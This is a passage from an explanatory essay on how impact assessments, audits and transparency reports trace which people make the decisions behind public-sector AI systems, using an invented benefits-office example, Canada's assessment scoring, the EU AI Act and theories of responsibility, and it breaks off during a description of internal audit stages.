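# Audits, Impact Assessments and Transparency Reports as Ways to Find Where AI Decisions Are Made and by Whom

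## What does it mean to say where an AI decision is made?

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who receives a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a visit from a social worker. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote by hand. Others are statistical models that a developer (the organisation that builds the system) has trained on past cases. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Lawmakers and campaigners increasingly want developers and deployers to examine their systems and publish what they find. They have mostly asked for algorithmic impact assessments (written before use), audits (checks against a stated norm) and transparency reports (published accounts of systems or decisions). People often use these documents to find out who made a decision and at what stage. This is hard to establish because the outcome for one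 person usually depends on choices that several people made months or years apart.

### Decision points

A decision point is a moment in the design, purchase or use of an AI system when someone makes a choice that affects outcomes and could have chosen differently. The first is the choice of a goal. A benefits office, for example, may want to recover money it has overpaid, or to find people who claim less than they could. Someone then decides whether to buy a system or build one. The builders choose the data and the target, which is the quantity the model will predict. Someone sets a threshold, the score above which a case triggers some action. Managers fit the output into a procedure, an official acts on a particular case, and if the person affected appeals, another official or a tribunal hears the appeal. Throughout, someone can change the system or stop it, and leaving it alone is also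 a decision.

The choice of target looks technical and is easy to overlook. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of risk prediction with large language models (the technology behind chatbots), gives the example of child welfare hotline workers, who must decide whether to screen out a report about a child, meaning close it without an investigation. They need to know how likely another report is within six months if they screen this one out. But where past reports were investigated, the recorded outcomes may reflect how the investigation and any services changed the family's risk. In the paper's notation, the right target is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome for a case with characteristics X if nobody intervenes. A developer who trains on the observed outcomes could end up with low scores for the very families whom the services had helped, and a hotline worker could not tell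 this from the score.

Thresholds raise a similar difficulty. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025), which is mainly about medicine, treats choosing a threshold as a separate step from prediction and describes many competing justifications for that choice in the literature. A common recommendation is to switch treatment when the estimated probability of an event exceeds one half. In 1975, Pauker and Kassirer showed how to derive the best threshold from the probabilities and from how much each outcome matters to the patient, but later practice has generally not built on their result. The best threshold can be far from one half. Guidance on bowel-cancer screening for people over 85 amounts to a threshold of 1.0, meaning that no estimated risk would justify the procedure.

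### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 10,000 claims, and a model gives each one a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of an overpayment. With the threshold at 0.7, the office sends 500 claims to investigation. Somebody lowers the threshold to 0.6, and the office sends 1,200. Caseworkers review the files and cancel 5% of the investigations.

The new threshold put 700 more claimants under investigation, raising the total from 500 to 1,200. Caseworkers cancel 60 of these investigations, which leaves 1,140. Under the old threshold, they would have cancelled 25 at the same rate and left 475. The change of threshold therefore accounts for 665 of the remaining investigations. If twelve caseworkers share the files equally, each handles 100 and cancels five on average.

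A caseworker who lets an investigation go ahead can fairly be said to have decided something too. Counted this way, the twelve caseworkers together decided 1,200 cases, but none of them decided more than 100, while whoever moved the threshold decided 700. This count generously assumes that each caseworker weighs the file instead of deferring to the score.

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 also involved a moral judgement. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, so that six in ten of the claims scoring 0.6 really are overpaid. Write *p* for the score, *B* for the good done by catching an overpayment, and *C* for the harm done by investigating someone whose claim is correct. An investigation is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, so the break-even threshold is *C*/(*B* + *C*). A threshold of 0.7 therefore suits an office that gives the harm of a needless investigation about 2.3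 times the weight of the good of catching an overpayment. At 0.6 the ratio is 1.5. Whoever changed the setting reduced the relative weight given to harming claimants by more than a third, perhaps without noticing.

The threshold may instead follow from an earlier decision about staffing. If a manager has just hired more investigators and picks whatever threshold keeps them busy, the person who set the staffing budget decided how many people to investigate. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) makes a related criticism of public agencies, which it says work on the accuracy of their predictions but seldom weigh this against other options, such as expanding their capacity to screen people.

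| Decision point | In the invented office | Who might answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Recover overpayments; do not look for underpaid claimants | Minister or agency head |
| Buying or building | Buy a scoring model from a company | Head of procurement; official who approved the purchase |
| Choosing data and target | Predict "overpayment found" from past investigations | Developer's data scientists; policy official who accepted the target |
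| Setting the threshold | Move it from 0.7 to 0.6 | Head of the fraud unit; analyst who changed the setting |
| Fitting the output into a procedure | Suspend payments during an investigation | Operations manager |
| Acting on a case | Continue or cancel the investigation | Caseworker |
| Hearing an appeal | Uphold or reverse the result | Review officer or tribunal |
| Changing or stopping the system | Keep it running after complaints rise | Agency head |

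Political scientists noticed this shift well before the current wave of AI. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described large public agencies in which officials once had ample discretion over individual clients. In some of these agencies, those officials had disappeared, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors.

The law still tends to focus on the final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. *Is That Your Final Decision?*, by Binns and Veale, examines how Article 22 applies to processes with several stages, some manual and some automated. According to a review of their article in the online legal journal Jotwell, perhaps the most significant problem is that the GDPR considers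 only the final decision, and so ignores how earlier automated decisions shape the options of the person who makes it. In the invented office, a caseworker makes the final decision but never sees the 8,800 claims below the threshold.

### Causing, being to blame, being liable and being accountable

The names in the table are only candidates, because "answering for" a decision can mean several things. Suppose an analyst lowered the threshold on the instructions of the head of the fraud unit. The analyst is causally responsible for the 700 extra investigations, which would not have happened without the change, but so are the head of the unit and the people who built the model. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, points out that causal responsibility connects a person's act with an outcome, along with the acts of many others, and does not by itself make that person the most important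 cause.

Moral responsibility also requires, on the standard view that Thompson defends, that the person acted without excusable ignorance and without compulsion, and so could have done otherwise. The analyst may offer the familiar excuse that somebody else would have changed the setting anyway, but if this excuses the analyst, it also excuses each possible replacement, and nobody is responsible. Officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the range of options, but the analyst could still have objected or put a warning in writing. Ignorance of particular mistakes does not excuse the head of the unit if any competent official would have known that mistakes of that sort were likely.

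Legal liability falls on whoever the law requires to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The agency itself may be liable even where no individual did anything wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay leaves out much that is useful in the broader idea of responsibility.

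*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, who is obliged to explain and defend his or her conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass a judgement that may have consequences for the actor. The forum may be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine or dismissal, or informal, such as having to give an account in front of television cameras. Bovens included consequences because the possibility of them distinguishes holding someone to account from receiving information that the actor volunteered. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because it does not oblige any particular forum to scrutinise what an organisation has published.

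A person can be accountable in this sense for something they neither caused nor could have prevented, as ministers often are for their departments. In the invented office, the analyst made the change, the head of the unit is the most likely person to blame, the agency may have to pay, and its chief executive appears before the parliamentary committee. If an official form has a box for "the person responsible", any of them could be named in it.

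### The problem of many hands

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes the problem of many hands, in which many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, so it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that the usual responses, which hold the top of the hierarchy or the whole group responsible, distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and could have avoided.

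The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in a 1996 essay. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits it for machine learning. The 1996 essay found many hands at four levels. Companies produce software without any one person being responsible for every development decision. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules. Programs depend on other programs, and hardware can fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from faults in the code. The events closest to a harm are therefore often far from where somebody made the decision behind it. For example, a claimant in the invented office will have a letter with a caseworker's name on it.

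Machine learning involves more people in a decision. One group formulates the problem, others choose a type of model, train many versions and pick the "best" by a measure they have chosen, and others monitor the result in use. Many developers also start from models and toolkits that other companies made. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing harms back through such components as a technical problem that people can solve. They are more troubled that errors come to be treated as nobody's fault. A developer who promised 94% accuracy can say that each mistake was expected. In the benefits office that excuse would be misleading, because the number of people wrongly investigated depends on where somebody set the threshold.

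Bovens adds that new members of an organisation inherit rules from their predecessors, contribute some of their own, and often leave before the results are visible, so the organisation's conduct comes out of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can respond in four ways. Courts often hold the organisation itself accountable, so they don't have to identify the individuals responsible. Parliaments usually start with the highest official and leave the rest to internal discipline. A forum can also hold every member accountable for the conduct of the whole organisation, which is quick, but Bovens thought this suitable only in special circumstances, such as with small collegiate bodies like cabinets. Finally, it can judge each official by his or her own contribution, which is the fairest method but needs by far the most evidence about who did what.

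A long and careful document may still lack that evidence. Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people and produced a 567-page report full of new information, but deliberately declined to judge the individuals who had made the key decisions. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission. Thompson recommends looking forward as well as back, by putting specific people in charge, after a failure, of monitoring how the organisation works and making or recommending changes. Everyone will then know whom to blame if those people neglect this and another failure follows.

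### The responsibility gap

When many people contribute to an outcome, there are too many candidates for responsibility, but *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that for some machines there are none. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do and is responsible for defects, while the operator who runs it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. This division no longer works when a machine continues to learn while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift's settings had changed since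 it left the factory. Learning by trial and error also makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, but he does not think that society could realistically do without such machines.

This argument is persuasive about single outputs of a system that keeps learning, but much less so about the choices that surround them, some of which appear in Matthias's own examples. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. In another example, the programmer of a program that diagnoses lung cancer deliberately made missed cancers rare and accepted more false alarms in exchange, weighing one error against another as somebody did in the benefits office.

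Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be appalling if the driver said that this had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an explanation, even if a short one, because he caused the harm and drivers have an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener holds that these two conditions are enough to make someone morally answerable, even without fault. If a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and user all contributed, and all had a duty to guard against accidents, so on this view all are answerable.

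Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a conclusive argument, and some philosophers deny that the lorry driver is answerable at all. The reply also changes the question slightly. Matthias was concerned with whom we can justly blame or hold liable, and Kiener with who owes an explanation, so both could be right about the same crash. Still, Kiener's version is more helpful for tracing a decision. If a dozen people owe an explanation, someone needs records to find out who they are and whom to approach first.

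### Assessments, audits and transparency reports

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured document that describes a system, its likely effects and its safeguards. The organisation responsible for the system usually completes it before use, for its own managers, for whoever must approve or supervise the system, and sometimes for the public. Accountability as Bovens defines it comes after the fact, so an assessment can at most prepare for it. That preparation may be very useful, since officials who expect awkward questions often adjust their plans in advance.

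An ethical audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation running it, against stated principles or norms. A bias audit is narrower and compares a system's outcomes across groups of people. Auditors may be employees or outsiders, may work before launch, after an incident or continuously, and may report to the organisation, a regulator or the public. Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior* that some auditors compare a model's inputs with its outputs, while others study governance and try to find out who knew what, and when. Comparing inputs with outputs might reveal that the invented office investigates one group more than another, but an auditor would have to study the office to learn who moved the threshold. Diakopoulos also stresses that some forum must understand and use the information audits produce.

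A transparency report is an organisation's published account of its AI systems, or of the decisions it makes with them. It is normally written once the systems are in use, for customers, regulators and the public. Governments also keep registers, which are public lists of the AI systems they use, with a standard entry for each. Unless a law prescribes the contents, the organisation chooses what to disclose. Its readers become a forum in Bovens's sense only if they can question the organisation and impose consequences based on its answers.

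## What does an algorithmic impact assessment ask about decisions and the people responsible?

The idea of an algorithmic impact assessment comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires United States federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed project would affect the "quality of the human environment". Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed a similar evaluation for public agencies that want to use automated decision systems. They acknowledged that environmental impact statements had by no means solved environmental problems, but noted that the statements had a reputation for making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and informing the public about complicated science.

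The process has five steps. First, the agency reviews a system before committing to it. It then publishes its definition of an "automated decision system", discloses each system's purpose, reach and timetable, assesses the likely harms, and proposes how outside researchers will get access. Next, the public can comment. If the agency still refuses to fix a problem, such as an undisclosed or badly assessed system, members of the public can complain to an oversight body or go directly to court. Finally, the agency repeats the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

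Most of this happens around one decision, the acquisition of the system, which can otherwise be hard to see. The data analysis company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its platform for free, which made the acquisition less visible to the city council, and Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted an assessment regardless of how the agency acquired the system. They also wanted agencies to look beyond the software, for example at how judges and police officers influence the inputs of a risk tool and interpret its outputs. But the initial disclosures do not name any official. The agency as a whole answers to the public, and it does not have to say who inside it chose the system.

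### How Canada scores a project

Canada has required algorithmic impact assessments from its federal departments since 2019. Its employment and transport agencies, its Department of Veterans Affairs and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police have completed them, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024). The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run, sets the rules, and its secretariat maintains the assessment questionnaire. The rules cover earlier stages of a decision than Article 22 of the GDPR does. They apply to a system that supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision, according to the secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

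The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current questionnaire, which has 65 scored questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning what the department has done to manage the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
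| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

If an assessment's mitigation points are below 80% of their maximum of 77, the final score equals the risk points. If they reach 80%, the final score is 85% of the risk points. The department divides the final score by 169 to find the impact level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

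Suppose a project has 90 risk points. That is 53% of 169, so it belongs in Level III. The department needs at least 62 mitigation points for the reduction, because 80% of 77 is 61.6. If it has them, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II.

This is a crude way to give credit for precautions. A department needs 62 mitigation points to get the 15% reduction, with no partial reduction below that and no benefit from the remaining 15 points. The points can come from any of the precautions, and since the de-risking measures alone are worth 67, a department can get the full reduction without scoring anything for consultation. With the reduction, projects with risk scores of up to about 59% can be placed in Level II, and those with up to about 88% in Level III.

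### What depends on the level

The level determines who else has to be involved. Under the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a Level I system needed no outside review and no notice to the people affected. At Level II, the department had to consult at least one expert, publish the review or a summary, and tell clients it was using the system. At Level III, a human had to make the final decision in each case, and the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve the system before it went into operation. At Level IV, the department had to consult at least two experts, and the Treasury Board had to approve the system.

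Moving the project with 90 points from Level III to Level II would therefore have removed both the official who had to decide each case and the deputy head who had to approve the system. Somebody could legitimately have decided to collect one more mitigation point and so changed who made all the later decisions.

At Level IV, the department needed permission from an outside body that could refuse it, which is a forum in Bovens's sense. At Level III, the head of the same department gave the approval, and the two lower levels required no special approval. The department itself calculates the score that determines the level. The Secretariat oversees compliance, but it has to notice a problem before institutions or individuals can face the consequences the directive allows.

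The instructions make this self-scoring more generous. A respondent who doesn't know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. A department therefore gets no credit for a safeguard if it doesn't know whether it has one, but it also records the lowest risk when it can't answer a risk question. If the team with 90 points had been unable to answer questions worth six of them, it would have recorded 84, or just under 50%, and reached Level II without any mitigation.

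The rule makes some sense early on. Departments should complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase, when much is undecided, and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers match what was built. An unknown answer the second time is a warning. Departments that buy commercial systems are probably the most likely to have unknown answers, since a supplier may know things about the design that the department does not. A few questions have an "unsure" or "unknown" option that requires an explanation, which seems better. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave the same lowest-score instruction in an earlier version of the tool, so it has stayed in place through at least one revision.

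### Which questions locate a decision

The "decision" area has only one scored question, worth 8 of the 169 points, or less than 5%. In the wording given in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), the respondent ticks whether the decision relates to health, social assistance, employment, policing and so on. A separate question requires a description of the decision, but nothing in this part of the questionnaire covers who makes it or at what stage.

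Other parts are more useful for finding the people responsible. The respondent must give their own name and job title, and the name of the Assistant Deputy Minister (ADM) responsible for the programme. An ADM is a senior civil servant one rank below the deputy head. The ADM's name matters because the directive makes the ADM, or someone else the deputy head names, responsible for nearly everything that follows: the assessment, the notices, the tests for bias, the legal advice and the arrangements for appeals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that this person should also approve the assessment, and the current guidance requires departments to approve their updates. The ADM is therefore accountable for the system, but might have had no contact with the supplier and might not know about the system's thresholds.

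Respondents must also state who developed the system and who configured it. These may differ, because a department can buy a finished product and then adjust it or pay someone else to. The answers are institutions rather than individuals: the department itself, another federal institution, another government, or a non-government third party. If the department has customised a commercial product, it must specify what was changed and who did the work. Respondents also answer yes or no to whether the department has assigned accountability for the system's design, development and maintenance, without saying to whom.

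Some questions cover the reasons for a choice but not who made it. Respondents explain why they preferred automation to the alternatives, which trade-offs they considered between clients' interests and the programme's objectives, why they chose the model and, if they excluded data, why.

None of the questions about the project, system, algorithm, decision, impact or data covers who sets a threshold. The closest items are a request to describe the criteria for evaluating clients' data and a question about how serious it would be if the system wrongly included or overlooked someone.

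The invented benefits office's published answers could easily be identical before and after it lowered its threshold, even though the change more than doubled the number of investigations. The office would still be using the same model, from the same supplier, on the same data. It would have reported both times that the system applied to 100% of clients, because every claim gets a score. The harm of wrongly including one person would be the same, though more people would suffer it. The office must update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, but the head of the fraud unit could argue that neither had.

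### The Employment Insurance assessment

Canada's Employment Insurance programme pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. According to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, this has produced about 300,000 work items a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to sort older recalculations by whether the benefit would rise, fall or stay the same. The programme could then close the files where the model predicted no change and let officers concentrate on the others.

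The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire, and the project scored 30 risk points, which put it in Level I. It had 29 mitigation points, too few for a reduction. Of the 30 risk points, 18 came from questions about data, such as whether the system used several sources, and one came from the type of decision.

The published document names the respondent, a senior economic analyst, and the analyst's branch. The Employment Insurance Program Performance unit developed the model in consultation with others in the programme. The department consulted its own legal, privacy, data governance, policy and communications staff, but nobody outside the federal government. The document does not name an ADM, so the current questionnaire is an improvement in that respect.

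The department earned two points for assigning accountability for the system, but did not say who was accountable. It reported that the audit trail, the record of what the system does, identified the authority named in legislation and all key decision points, but answered "no" when asked whether the trail identified an authorised decision-maker. An investigator could perhaps use such a trail to find out which version of the model had sorted a claim and under what legal power, but not which official had the authority to decide it.

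The most important choice was arguably to close files based on a prediction. The department described the system as partial automation that supports an officer. Agents check a random selection of the "no change" claims, and an officer recalculates a claim if the client enquires. But many people in this group presumably get no individual review, and a claimant who doesn't know about an underpayment has little reason to enquire. The worst case the department described was the model putting a claim in the "no change" group when the person was entitled to a higher benefit. The department did not identify who had accepted that risk. When asked, it said there were no trade-offs between clients' interests and the programme's objectives.

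The size of the risk is also unclear. The department wrote that the model accurately identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. If this means that 90% of the claims the model puts in this group belong there, then 10,000 out of every 100,000 do not, and some of those claimants are owed money. But it could mean that the model finds 90% of all the claims that need no change, in which case we can't work out from it how many underpaid claimants are among the closed files. The model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Someone had to decide what share of the votes was enough to close a file, even if only by accepting the software's default, but the document doesn't state the share or name the person.

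| Decision point | What respondents must now state | What the Employment Insurance document shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Motives, clients' needs, alternatives considered; name of the responsible ADM | Reduce a backlog and lower costs; no decider named |
| Buying or building | Which institutions developed and configured the system | Built by Employment Insurance Program Performance |
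| Choosing data and target | Who collected the data; why the team chose the model | The department's own data; no one named as choosing the three groups |
| Setting the threshold | Criteria applied to clients' data, but not who set a threshold | No threshold and no decider |
| Fitting the output into a procedure | The system's role; full or partial automation | Programme may close "no change" files; no decider named |
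| Acting on a case | Whether the system makes the decision or supports an officer | Officers handle priority cases; audit trail does not show the authorised decision-maker |
| Hearing an appeal | Details of the process for challenging a decision | A process exists; no office named |
| Changing or stopping the system | Whether a group is responsible for improvements | The department logs changes; accountability "assigned", holder not named |

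It also seems that nobody checked the answers very closely. The department used the same paragraph about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effects on people's rights and freedoms would be small. It took four risk points because the system connects to other IT systems and one mitigation point because the system doesn't connect to any others, which is hard to reconcile. This shows that a department could publish an assessment in this condition, but one assessment can't show how carefully other departments fill in the form.

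### Europe and Colorado

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. It applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Under the text adopted in 2024, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, who is likely to be affected, and the specific risks to them. It must also describe its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure.

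The description of the process should show where in a procedure the system has its effect, and the description of internal governance should show who deals with a failure. But Article 27 does not expressly require the deployer to name an official or to say who chose a threshold. The results do reach an outside reader, because the deployer must report them to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

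These duties do not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the EU's member states gave the law their final approval, the law firm Shumaker's client note *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* advised organisations to update their compliance calendars.

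The Dutch government already had a more searching model. In 2021, researchers at Utrecht University produced the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA), or fundamental rights and algorithms impact assessment, for the Ministry of the Interior. It guides a discussion among people with different jobs and gives no score. They discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the algorithm, then how staff will use the output, and then whether any interference with fundamental rights is justified. Early on, the group records who is involved in developing, using and maintaining the algorithm, how they have divided responsibilities, and who has final responsibility. Canada's question about accountability, by contrast, can be answered with "yes". The weakness of the Dutch approach is that it depends on the right people attending and on someone writing down what they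 said.

Colorado also tried to require assessments from private companies. The law, as passed in 2024, would make a company that uses a high-risk system for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters assess it every year, and again within 90 days of a substantial modification. The assessment would cover the system's purpose, risk of discrimination, data, performance measures and oversight after launch. The company would have to keep the assessment and show it to the state attorney general on demand, but would not have to publish it or name the people who had made the choices. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the law.

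### Who chooses what counts as an impact?

All these forms rest on the assumption that a system has impacts a careful assessor can find and write down. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues dispute this in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*. They studied assessments in other fields and concluded that assessors construct impacts as measurable stand-ins for the harm people suffer. For example, an environmental assessor estimates how much a project would raise pollutant levels in a river compared with not building it, but does not measure the illness or ruined crops that might follow. The pollution is real, but the impact is constructed because somebody chose to measure pollution and not something else.

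The impacts that an assessment measures may be a poor stand-in for the harms people suffer. In 2018, Facebook commissioned a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants checked for effects on the rights listed in international declarations. They reported an impact on security, for example, because the company might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. Metcalf and colleagues object that the report never mentioned the refugee crisis that critics accused Facebook of contributing to, in which 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh. Facebook was also free to decide which findings to act on, so it was left to hold itself accountable.

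*Assembling Accountability*, a related report from the same group, Data & Society, gives an example from hiring. The impact of a hiring system might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is someone's unfair exclusion from a job. The report also points out that systems can do harm even when they work as intended. A mistaken facial recognition match may lead police to arrest the wrong person, but an accurate system can also deter people from attending a protest.

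The choice of which impact to measure influences who has to explain their decisions. If the invented benefits office measures how often its system's predictions are wrong, the obvious people to question are the developer's data scientists. If it measures how many weeks innocent claimants spend without money, the obvious person to question is the operations manager who suspends payments during an investigation. If the harm would occur even with perfect predictions, the person to question is whoever decided to use the system. Choosing what to measure is therefore also a decision point, and the organisation under assessment often controls it.

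Metcalf and colleagues apply the criticism to Canada, agreeing with Canadian critics that scoring yes-or-no answers is a shallow form of accountability because departments didn't have to account for how a system worked or which measures they had used. The Employment Insurance document, with its points for unspecified accountability and its repeated paragraph, supports this criticism. The questionnaire has since changed. The questions about the project's risks no longer include one they quoted, on whether the stakes of the decision were very high. Respondents must now explain how they rated the effects on people's rights and which human rights frameworks they used. They may still answer poorly, but blank or evasive answers are now easier to recognise.

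As a remedy, Metcalf and colleagues propose that experts of several kinds and the people affected agree on what to measure, and that the result go before a forum that can order changes. This would probably produce measures closer to the harms, but it is slow, and no single method would suit every system. The advantage of a scored form is that any department can complete it and certain duties follow automatically. Even Metcalf and colleagues accept that an organisation studying itself is better than no study at all.

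### What regulators could learn from the documents

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, is also sceptical, but thinks that assessments could be worthwhile even when organisations complete them grudgingly. He writes mainly about private companies and distinguishes two purposes. One is to make developers think about a system's effects while it is still easy to change. The other is to record what they decided during development and why.

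Selbst expects the first purpose to work only in organisations that feel some social obligation. A company that merely wants to comply will fit the assessment around its existing aims, such as making a profit and avoiding liability. The second purpose is less demanding because it does not require every company to comply fully. Selbst explains that the public cannot currently see how specific design decisions affect the results, or how companies turn policy goals into systems, and the people who know have little incentive to tell anyone. If the law made them document this, regulators could learn which kinds of choices lead to which kinds of harm and write better rules later.

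Selbst concedes there are reasons to skip this stage. Some uses, such as facial recognition, may be dangerous enough to justify stricter rules at once. Reformers may also get only one chance to pass a law, and waste it on paperwork. He replies that legislators who act without the information would only partly understand what they were regulating, and would meet more resistance from industry.

The Employment Insurance document is a fair test of this more modest hope, although it comes from a government department. A regulator could learn from it that an agency was willing to close benefit files on the basis of a random forest and described its accuracy with a single figure, but not why 90% was good enough or whether anyone had proposed something better. The second purpose therefore requires a record of the alternatives people considered and their reasons for rejecting them, as well as the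 completed form. It does not necessarily require their names, because a regulator can learn how organisations generally choose thresholds without knowing who chose each one, though a claimant who wants someone to answer for a closed file does need to know.

Selbst suggests looking for "pause points", stages in development at which a company could share information with outsiders. A company might, for instance, record its choice of target before training a model and its choice of threshold before launch, so that each record dates from the time of the decision. If somebody later changed the threshold, the regulator would at least have the original figure and the reason for it, and could ask the company who made the change.

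## How does an ethical audit trace decisions through an organisation, and can auditors see enough?

In an impact assessment, an organisation answers questions about its own system. An auditor can ask for the evidence behind those answers, compare employees' accounts, and ask follow-up questions. Whether the auditor can identify who made a decision depends on what they examine and what the organisation lets them see.

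### Outputs, code and the organisation

*Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three ways to audit a system. A functionality audit examines the rationale behind the system's decisions, a code audit examines its source code, and an impact audit examines the type, severity and frequency of its effects. The paper adds that an auditor can also examine a person or an organisational unit. For tracing decisions, the simplest division is between audits of outputs, of code and of the organisation.

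In the invented benefits office, an auditor of outputs could analyse past results or submit test claims. They would notice that investigations had more than doubled, and might work out that the threshold had fallen. An auditor of the code could find the new setting of 0.6 and perhaps the user account that entered it. Only an auditor of the organisation would ask who had requested the change and why.

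| Decision point | Audit of outputs | Audit of code | Audit of the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Little | The goal as programmers wrote it | Who set the goal and why |
| Buying or building | Nothing | Which components came from suppliers | Who approved the purchase |
| Choosing data and target | Patterns of error that suggest a poor choice | What the model learned to predict | Who accepted the target |
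| Setting the threshold | An estimate | The exact figure, perhaps with a user account | Who asked for it and why |
| Fitting the output into a procedure | Effects on people, if the data include them | Automated steps only | Who designed the procedure |
| Acting on a case | How often staff depart from the score | Little | How staff explain their choices |
| Hearing an appeal | How often appeals succeed | Nothing | Who hears them, on what evidence |
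| Changing or stopping the system | Changes in results over time | Version history | Who could have stopped it |

The last column matters because many failures begin before anyone writes any code. Mökander and colleagues cite safety engineering research which found that most serious errors come from flawed requirements rather than programming mistakes. An auditor who read only the code would find that the program met its requirements, and could miss the flaws in them. An auditor who looked only at the organisation could miss harm to the people affected, because minutes and job descriptions do not show how the system treats them. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommend using several kinds of audit together.

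### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before it launches a product. Most of the researchers worked at Google. They illustrate the method with an invented consultancy that has two clients, one that wants a tool to screen for child abuse and one that wants photo booths that take a picture when someone smiles.

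The first stage, scoping, establishes what the system is for. The product team hands over its requirements document and a statement of the ethical principles it means to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of its social effects. They hardly interact with the system itself at this stage.

In the second stage, mapping, the auditors identify the people in the product and engineering teams and record what each contributed. Raji and colleagues intend this "stakeholder map" to serve as an internal record of individual accountability and as a list of people to contact in any later inquiry. But in one passage they describe the map as covering the people who worked on the product, and in another as covering those who took part in the audit. A company that followed the second description would have a record of who helped the auditors but perhaps not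 of who chose the threshold.

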